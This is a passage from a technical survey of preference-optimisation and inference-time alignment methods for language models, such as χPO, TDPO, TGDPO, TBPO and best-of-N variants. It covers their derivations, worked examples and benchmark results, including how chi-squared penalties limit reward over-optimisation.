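One choice of $h$ turns this into $\log(1+R)$, which is the DPO loss. Any other strictly convex, smooth $h$ has the same optimum, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, and changes only how much weight each pair receives during training. The version that Kim and colleagues recommend reduces to $\sqrt{R}$ at the setting they used for summarisation.

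Whether the objection counts against f-DPO depends on what a developer wants. DPO's optimum is correct for a problem with a reverse KL penalty, but nothing in the preference data makes that penalty the correct one. A developer who wants rare answers to keep more probability therefore has a reason to move the optimum. BPO is a better fit for developers who only want better training, since they have no such reason.

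In the Pythia experiment, again on 100 prompts, the recommended version of BPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the human-preferred responses, against DPO's 48.5%. It also had higher entropy, 3.01 against 2.80. The gap in win rate was wider on Reddit summaries, 61.0% to 47.0%. Adding BPO's reweighting to f-DPO raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.5% with forward KL and from 52.0% to 55.0% with Jensen-Shannon. Adding it to SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 53.7% to 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a larger test with 805 prompts.

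## A chi-squared penalty against reward over-optimisation (χPO)

f-DPO lets a developer choose a divergence but offers little guidance on which to choose. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for chi-squared, because they think KL is too weak to prevent reward over-optimisation. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO and comes with a proof that it is robust to gaps in the preference data.

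The argument starts with how far each penalty lets the probability of a single response rise. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL and up to $1+R/\beta$ under chi-squared. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, those limits are about 22,000 and 11. The difference matters most for rare responses, where reward models are least reliable.

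### Coverage and pessimism

To make this precise, Huang and colleagues use the coverage coefficient, which measures how well responses from the reference model represent those of another policy:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient equal to one divided by that response's reference probability. In the running example, the coefficient is 2 for always answering fully and 5 for always refusing. It would be a million for always giving a response that the reference model gives one time in a million.

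The coefficient limits how much worse a reward model can become when the policy changes. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward $\hat r$ on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big|\hat r-r\big|=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\big|\hat r-r\big|\right]\le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$$

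KL gives no comparable protection. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response one time in a million, and a policy gives it 5% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference model. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.5, but its coverage coefficient is about 2,500, so its average reward error could be 50 times $\varepsilon$.

The chi-squared divergence, as Huang and colleagues define it, equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$. Penalising it therefore discourages the policy from shifting towards responses where the reward model may be wrong. This is a form of pessimism, the principle of lowering the estimated value of options with little supporting data. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset.

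The theory distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee, which ensures a good result only if the data cover every policy that training could produce, including absurd ones. Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained model will do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, even if they leave out others. A dataset with many sensible prose answers and none in verse could meet the single-policy condition but not the all-policy one.

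### Adding KL back

Chi-squared alone fails the condition on $f'$ at zero, so the DPO substitution breaks down. Huang and colleagues fix this by adding a KL penalty to the chi-squared one. With $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as before, the combined function and its derivative are

$$f(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2+u\log u,\qquad f'(u)=u+\log u$$

This derivative meets the condition, so the χPO loss is the DPO loss with $u+\log u$ in place of $\log u$:

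$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[u_w+\log u_w\big]-\beta\big[u_l+\log u_l\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The full algorithm also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to between $-2R$ and $2R$. When a response has become much more likely than it was, $u$ is far larger than $\log u$ and the chi-squared term dominates. When a response has become much less likely, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO. The KL term is needed only for the substitution, and the guarantee holds even if its weight is much smaller.

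The table applies the method to the running example, training for helpfulness. The last column adds a fourth response, which the reward model mistakenly scores 10. The reference model gives this response one time in a thousand, and the refusal's probability is reduced by the same amount.

| Penalty | A: full answer | B: cautious answer | C: refusal | Average helpfulness | Share of the overrated response, if added |
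|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1.74 | 82% |
| χPO, β = 1 | 0.666 | 0.246 | 0.088 | 1.58 | 0.8% |
| KL, β = 1.9 | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.093 | 1.58 | 8% |

With only the three original responses, χPO is almost indistinguishable from KL with a larger β. The reference model produces all three fairly often, so none of their probabilities can rise very far. But when the overrated response is included, KL gives it ten times as much probability as χPO does at equal helpfulness. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but the difference is small if policies cannot move far from the reference model.

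### Two responses missing from the data

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single prompt and four possible responses. Two of them, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each have a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the dataset. The true reward is 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$. The learner knows that one of the two has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which.

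With $n=10$, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. Both hypotheses then fit the data equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. The next table shows the consequences for β = 0.1.

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
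| DPO | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.936 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.724 | 0.002 | 0.259 | 0.016 | 0.36 |

No method could learn that $a_1$ is best, because the data contain no information about it. A sensible method could still learn to give $a_0$, which is common and reasonably good. DPO instead puts 94% of its probability on a worthless response that nobody rated. It also cuts the probability of $a_0$ from 0.5 to 0.063. Researchers have also seen the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall in real DPO runs.

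A larger β would prevent DPO's failure in this one-prompt version. With the best β for each method, DPO falls short of always giving $a_0$ by 0.16 and χPO by 0.13. At $n=1000$ the shortfalls are 0.030 and 0.003. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which a large β makes DPO learn too little. No single β then suits both prompts, and DPO's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log n$, while χPO's shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Going from 10 comparisons to 1,000 divides the first rate by three and the second by ten. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO, a popular remedy, also fails on this construction.

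### The guarantee and its limits

The proof uses the chi-squared penalty to offset error in the learned reward. The learned reward can overestimate the trained policy's value by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is that policy's coverage coefficient, and the penalty subtracts $\beta C/2$, up to a constant. Since $C$ grows faster than its square root, the penalty exceeds the overestimate once $C is large enough, and the overestimate minus the penalty is never more than $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, however far the policy moves.

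The full theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ at once. Here $J$ is true average reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, $V$ is a bound on the reward gaps those policies can imply, and $\lesssim$ hides constants:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\, C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\, n}$$

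The second term comes from being too cautious and grows with β, while the third comes from over-optimisation and shrinks as β increases. At the best β, both are no larger than the first term.

That β depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$, which is unknown, and Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear how to choose it from data. A β chosen without knowing the coverage still gives a guarantee, but one that grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. The factor $e^{2R}$ is also a serious problem, because at $R=5$ it is about 22,000, and making up for it would take nearly 500 million times as much data. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model and note that earlier analyses contain it too. The theorem is therefore useful for showing what the error depends on, but not for predicting its size.

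The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee if preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The bound $V$ must also hold for every pair of possible responses, whereas the clipping in the loss affects only pairs in the dataset.

The theorem also assumes that the reference model generated the responses people compared. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often break this condition by training small models on answers generated by larger ones. Its alternative, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses that are likely under all of them.

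### Testing χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on Reddit TL;DR and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
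| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and the two methods perform equally well there, within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. Some of that advantage arises because, at the same β, χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's full KL penalty, so it is always more strongly regularised. The experiment shows that poor settings harm χPO much less than DPO, but not that χPO produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO. χPO can still over-optimise, since its win rate at β = 0.05 drops by eight points between the second and fourth epochs.

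Barla and colleagues ran an independent test on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers come from many models, including GPT-4. They measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best epoch.

| | χPO | DPO with added fine-tuning loss | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.7% | 69.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 72.4% | 87.2% |

χPO clearly improved both models even though the data broke its main assumption. PEPO did better still, but it has to run several models to generate each answer.

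### Why best-of-N gets worse

The same analysis applies to best-of-$N$ sampling. The overrated response that the reference model gives one time in a thousand wins whenever it appears among the samples. The chance of this is 1% with 10 samples, 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Using more computation to draw more samples makes the output worse because it turns up more of the reward model's mistakes.

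Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound. Up to constants, and once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall against a policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$\frac{R\,C^{\pi^*}\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-$N$ can multiply a response's probability by up to $N$. $N$ therefore controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to errors. Even at the best $N$, the shortfall can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the theoretical optimum is a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is about 0.046, more than four times $\varepsilon$.

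Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two roles by applying the chi-squared penalty during generation. Nothing has to be read back into a reward, so the KL part is unnecessary and the target policy is simply

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

The algorithm samples $N$ responses, scores them, and finds the $\lambda$ at which the multipliers average one. It then goes through a batch of samples, accepts each with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. In the running example with β = 1, $\lambda$ is 0.375. The algorithm always accepts a full answer, accepts a cautious answer 38% of the time, and never accepts a refusal. This gives the chi-squared policy worked out earlier, (0.8125, 0.1875, 0). If the overrated response is added, its share stays near 1% however large $N$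 becomes.

This algorithm reaches the optimal rate when β is well chosen, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows. It needs roughly $R/\beta$ samples, whereas simulating the KL policy in the same way can take $e^{R/\beta}$. As with χPO, the best β depends on unknown quantities.

The experiments used questions with right and wrong answers. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and a budget of 8,192 samples, InferenceTimePessimism had higher average accuracy than best-of-$N$ in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain was on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, with OASST, the smallest reward model. Best-of-$N$ lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. The comparison also tuned β but held $N$ fixed at a very large value,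 where best-of-$N$ is at its weakest.

Sriraman and Block (2026) later challenged part of this analysis in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate, meaning how often a response beats one from the reference model. By that measure, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared method can be worse than the best alternative by an arbitrarily large factor. This is because a rare but disastrous response can greatly lower the average reward but can lose only one comparison. Best-of-$N$ still deteriorates when $N$ is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of samples, for example the top tenth.

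The choice between these results depends on what a developer wants to avoid. Win rate suits ordinary chat, where people judge quality by comparison. Average reward is the better measure when some mistakes are much worse than others. On the household chemicals question, for example, win rate would count a clumsy answer and a lethal one equally as losses.

### Penalising only suspicious responses

The chi-squared penalty depends on a response's score and on how far its probability has risen, so it holds back a rare, excellent answer just as much as a rare, bad one with the same score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this approach overly conservative and correct the score of each response instead. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the internal features that the reward model computes. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so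 its squared error $e(x,y)$ serves as a warning sign. Their method, caution, runs best-of-$N$ on the adjusted score

$$\hat r(x,y)-\kappa\, e(x,y)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the correction. The idea reverses "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching states where its predictions fail.

Yu and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored them with OASST and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any $N$ up to 512, followed by the accuracy at $N = 512$.

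| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution beat the reward model's best result by 3.3 points and removed most of the decline. The paper's figures still show a drop of 1.5 points, although it describes the improvement with $N$ as monotonic. On the other two benchmarks, which contain harder problems, selecting the most familiar-looking answer worked better than using the reward model at all. OASST was therefore a poor reward model for these tasks, and the results may not carry over to a stronger one.

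Formatting may explain part of the gain. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and it fell to 996th when caution was applied. That answer also ignored the required format, which the predictor had seen many times in training. The choice of features matters too. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at $N=512$ never exceeded 74.9%. A predictor that fitted the features more closely did slightly worse, apparently because it could also predict unfamiliar responses.

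Caution has weaker theoretical support than the chi-squared methods because its proof covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards. The main experiments compare it with ordinary best-of-$N$, not with InferenceTimePessimism. The objection that chi-squared treats all unusual responses alike describes the penalty correctly, but it is still unclear how much this reduces accuracy in practice.

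## Scoring preferences token by token (TDPO and its successors)

f-DPO and χPO change how far a response's probability may move, but both still learn from one verdict on a response that may be hundreds of tokens long. Working out which tokens earned the verdict is known as credit assignment.

A minority of tokens probably matters most. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score individual tokens in a sample of responses to instructions. In the preferred responses, the top 35.6% of tokens carried 80% of the total reward. These scores are only GPT-4's estimates. Human raters almost never score individual tokens, so most methods try to derive token scores from ordinary preference pairs.

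### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats writing as a series of decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $c=(x,y_{<t})$. The action $a$ is the next token, and appending it to $c$ gives the next state. Any token can have a reward $r(c,a)$, though standard RLHF gives the whole reward at the last token.

Two quantities describe how things stand partway through a response. The value $V(c)$ is the reward the best policy can expect from state $c$ onwards, minus the KL penalty it will pay on the way. $Q(c,a)$ is the same quantity after committing to token $a$, so it equals $r(c,a)$ plus the value of the next state. Choosing a token is then the same problem as choosing a whole response, with $Q$ in place of the reward, and the formula for $\pi^*$ applies again:

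$$\pi^*(a\mid c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)\,e^{Q(c,a)/\beta}}{Z(c)},\qquad V(c)=\beta\log Z(c)$$

Taking logarithms gives the identity that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived for DPO:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}=Q(c,a)-V(c)$$

(Their $Q$ also includes $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is kept separate here.) The left-hand side is easy to compute from any DPO-trained model and its reference model. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, the reinforcement learning term for the gain in expected future reward, net of the penalty, from choosing that token.

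The running example shows how this works if each response is two tokens long. Suppose the first token opens either an answer or a refusal, and the second makes an answer full or cautious. The refusal's second token is certain, so its score is zero. With β = 1 and training for helpfulness:

| Token | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi^*$ | $Q$ | $V$ | Score, $Q-V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: opens an answer | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.73 | 1.55 | 0.18 |
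| First: opens a refusal | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.55 | −1.55 |
| Second: makes the answer full | 0.625 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| Second: makes the answer cautious | 0.375 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.73 | −0.73 |

The scores add up to 0.45 for the full answer, −0.55 for the cautious answer and −1.55 for the refusal, which are the whole-response log-ratios from the original example. The sums match because each score equals the token's reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. When the scores are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V(x)$, the value at the prompt. $V(x)$ is DPO's $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels within each pair of responses.

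However, a token's score can differ from its reward. The token that opens an answer has a reward of 0 but scores 0.18 because it makes a good answer possible. The cautious ending has a reward of 1 but scores −0.73 because a better ending was available. The scores would be the same if the opening token's reward were one point higher and each ending's reward one point lower. Preference data on whole responses cannot show which part of a response the reward came from.

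The identity also holds only for the optimal policy. A real dataset constrains the total for each response, but many divisions among the tokens can produce the same total. Rafailov and colleagues therefore checked whether training produces a sensible division. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management, and scored both versions with a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B. The scores changed mainly at the two false details. This is encouraging, but the example was hand-picked, and they call for larger studies.

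Their search experiment gave firmer evidence. If the identity holds, searching for the most probable text under a DPO model amounts to searching for text with high reward. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, a familiar sign of over-optimisation.

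### TDPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to control drift at each token. They had noticed that during DPO training the policy drifts much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, starts from a slightly different $Q$. $Q_{\text{ref}}(c,a)$ is the expected reward if the policy chooses $a$ and the *reference model* writes the rest. At each state, the policy maximises expected $Q_{\text{ref}}$ minus a reverse KL penalty, which gives

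$$Q_{\text{ref}}(c,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The two responses in a pair pass through different states, so their $Z$ terms differ and do not cancel as they do in DPO. Zeng and colleagues remove them by subtracting the average of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ over the tokens the reference model might have chosen. $Z(c)$ is the same for all of those tokens, so it disappears, and the average log-ratio that remains is minus a forward KL:

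$$Q_{\text{ref}}(c,a)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(c,z)\big]=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

Summed over a response, the left-hand side is again the total reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Let $K(y)$ be the sum of the forward KLs at every position in response $y$, and $s(y)$ the log-ratio used in the DPO loss. The first version of the method, TDPO₁, minimises

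$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]+\beta\big[K(y_w)-K(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The sums are cheap to calculate, because a language model computes the probability of every possible next token anyway.

In the two-token example, the best policy under TDPO₁ is (0.781, 0.172, 0.047), compared with (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) for DPO. The log-ratio gap between the full answer and the refusal is 1.896, and the forward KL terms account for the remaining 0.104 of the true reward gap of 2. The policies differ because TDPO scores an opening by how the reference model would continue it, so it undervalues an opening whose best continuation is unlikely under the reference model.

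The sign of $K(y_w)$ is awkward for a method meant to limit drift. The loss falls as $K(y_w)$ rises, so TDPO₁ encourages the policy to drift along preferred responses and discourages it only along rejected ones. Zeng and colleagues recognised this and made a second version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]+\alpha\beta\big[\overline{K}(y_w)-K(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

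The bar means that training treats $K(y_w)$ as a fixed number, so the gradient does not push the policy to raise it. The coefficient α, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the correction. TDPO₂ is a practical adjustment that the derivation from the Bradley-Terry model no longer covers.

The experiments used models that were small or old even in 2024. On IMDB, with GPT-2 Large and β = 0.1, both versions reached higher reward than DPO at a given KL, and TDPO₂ did best. Values of α from 1 to 5 held drift down further but made the reward harder to raise. On HH-RLHF, Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B:

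| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33% | 4.915 |

TDPO₂ appears to improve both accuracy and variety, which would be unusual, but the DPO baseline here looks weak. The original f-DPO experiments measured 67.19% accuracy for ordinary DPO on the same dataset with a model of the same size, though the two papers may calculate accuracy slightly differently. When the models trained on HH-RLHF answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 preferred TDPO₂'s responses to those of DPO, PPO and TDPO₁.

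Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, reran TDPO on newer models and concluded that it performs very similarly to DPO. In four setups, the two methods' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by at most one point. However, the paper lists a KL-penalty scale of 0.01 for TDPO. If this is α, it is a fiftieth of the value Zeng and colleagues used, and a value this small makes the loss almost identical to DPO's.

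### Three uses for the token scores

TDPO changes the loss without asking which tokens deserve credit. Several later methods first train a DPO model, read off its token scores, and use them to train another model. (Developers can also use such scores to steer a model as it writes.)

Reinforced token optimisation, which Han Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the scores to PPO as rewards. Ordinary PPO receives a reward only at the last token, which makes learning slow and unstable. Token scores provide feedback sooner. In theory, they should leave the best policy unchanged, since they add up to the whole-response reward minus a constant. Zhu and colleagues cite the method among several whose token-level rewards substantially improved PPO.

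Yang and colleagues' SePO uses the scores to choose which tokens to train on. A small DPO-trained model scores every token in the dataset. SePO keeps the highest-scoring 30% in each preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one, then trains a larger model to raise the average log-probability of the first group relative to the second. This stage needs no reference model. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, SePO had the highest win rate for all five models tested. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B, it won 15.5% of comparisons against GPT-4, while SimPO won 14.7% and DPO 13.5%.

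Leaving tokens out may have contributed little to these gains. For LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.4% to 14.8% as SePO went from using a tenth of the tokens to using half, and stayed near 14.7% when it used more. The extra tokens were therefore unnecessary but did no harm. Selection may matter more with poor data. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13B model on HH-RLHF, whose responses are weaker than the model's own, SePO raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 13.6%, a gain of about eight questions out of 500, while DPO lowered it to 10.6%.

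SePO was less reliable in mathematics and coding, where it led in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. SePO also depends on the quality of the small scoring model. When that model was trained on less than 40% of the preference data, SePO made TinyLLaMA-Chat worse. For the 13B model, the threshold was 70%.

TGDPO keeps every token but gives each a weight. With $\hat r_t$ for the score of token $t$ from an earlier DPO model, it multiplies that token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by

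$$1+\alpha\hat r_t\ \text{ in the preferred response},\qquad 1-\alpha\hat r_t\ \text{ in the rejected response}$$

If a rater prefers the cautious answer to the refusal in the two-token example, setting α to 0.5 gives the opening token a weight of 1.09 and the cautious ending a weight of 0.64. Training therefore reinforces the decision to answer more than the decision to hold back detail.

One step in the derivation of TGDPO does not hold in general. Its weights prevent the $Z$ terms from cancelling, so Zhu and colleagues drop them, arguing that a constant inside $\sigma$ does not change which policy is best. This is true for a single preference label, where the loss always falls as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, but not when raters disagree. If 73% of them prefer one response, the full loss is lowest when the gap plus the constant equals 1, whereas the shortened loss is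 lowest when the gap alone equals 1. TGDPO is better understood as a reasonable way of weighting tokens than as the solution to the problem it starts from.

Its results are still good. The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, then Arena-Hard. PairRM and ArmoRM are the reward models that ranked the training responses.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 41.7, 30.4 | 39.8, 28.7 | 43.9, 34.3 |
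| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8, 36.2 | 37.0, 28.1 | 42.5, 40.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6, 23.2 | 26.2, 22.6 | 35.8, 25.4 |
| Gemma2-2B-it, ArmoRM | 40.8, 26.4 | 34.8, 21.1 | 43.0, 30.7 |

TGDPO also performed much better after long training. When Zhu and colleagues trained the first model until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 30.7% and SimPO's to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. However, TGDPO's results can depend heavily on the source of its token scores. Starting from a model with no earlier preference training, it reached 12.8% with DPO's token scores and 26.9% with SimPO's, compared with 16.4% for SimPO alone.

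### Comparing tokens instead of answers

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) observes that DPO leaves credit for individual tokens implicit. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that TDPO and similar methods do not really fix this. These methods still model preferences as comparisons between whole responses and then divide the resulting signal among tokens, so the loss does not require a good choice at each token. This would not matter with unlimited data, because a policy that matches every whole-response preference also has the right probability for every token. It could matter with a realistic dataset, where an early mistake can spoil the rest of a long answer.

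Their method, TBPO, assumes a preference between tokens at each position. The probability that the winner's token $t$ beats the loser's is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. Those tokens follow different beginnings, so one may look better only because the text before it was better. A correction, $\omega_t$, allows for this. TBPO-Q trains a small add-on network to estimate it, and TBPO-A uses the difference in forward KL between the two states. The loss then applies the Bregman matching from BPO to a separate ratio at each position,

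$$R_t=\left[\frac{\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\,\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}\;\omega_t\right]^{\beta}$$

and averages over positions up to the end of the shorter response. DPO's pressure on a pair fades once the total gap is wide enough, whereas TBPO keeps pressing at any position where the gap is still small.

The difficulty is that raters compared whole answers, not individual tokens. The fortieth word of one answer may have nothing to do with the fortieth word of the other. Nguyen and colleagues say that they do not copy the verdict to every position, but their final loss uses the same verdict at each one. If 88% of raters prefer the full answer to the refusal, each position's term is lowest when the model implies an 88% preference there. Under their own assumptions, odds multiply along a response, so two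 such positions would imply that 98% of raters prefer the full answer. The proof that TBPO finds the best policy is therefore doubtful, and the case for TBPO rests on the experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback and tested them on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
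|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

TDPO beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. BPO did slightly worse than DPO on both, so TBPO's lead probably comes from working token by token rather than from the Bregman loss. Without the correction, TBPO scored 68.37 on Llama 3 8B, about halfway between DPO and the full method. Flipping the preference labels in 10% of the training pairs reduced TBPO's scores to about 67.5, still above DPO trained on clean data.

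These benchmarks measure ability more than preference. In a direct comparison on MT-Bench, TBPO-Q's win rate against TDPO was 66% with one AI judge and 68% with the other, though the two judges agreed on only 67% of individual verdicts. On 200 HH-RLHF prompts, one judge chose TBPO-A's reply over the dataset's preferred response 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for TDPO and 87.5% for DPO. TBPO's replies were shorter, so length does not explain its lead. Training took 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A and 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q, compared with 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO.

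## Steering a frozen model with a reward model during decoding (GenARM)

Token scores can also guide a model as it generates text, without changing its weights. Training a 70-billion-parameter model is beyond most budgets, but a separate reward model can be much smaller than the model it guides. Papers on this approach call the frozen model the base model, and it serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove what the ideal guidance would be if the KL penalty applies to one token at a time. Using $Q_{\text{ref}}(c,a)$ again for the expected final reward if the model chooses token $a$ in state $c$ and the base model writes the rest, the rule is

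$$\pi(a\mid c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)\,e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(c,a)/\beta}$$

TDPO starts from the same rule, which came close to the RLHF optimum in the two-token example. Estimating $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the harder problem, because it is an average over every way the base model might finish the answer.

### Scoring unfinished text

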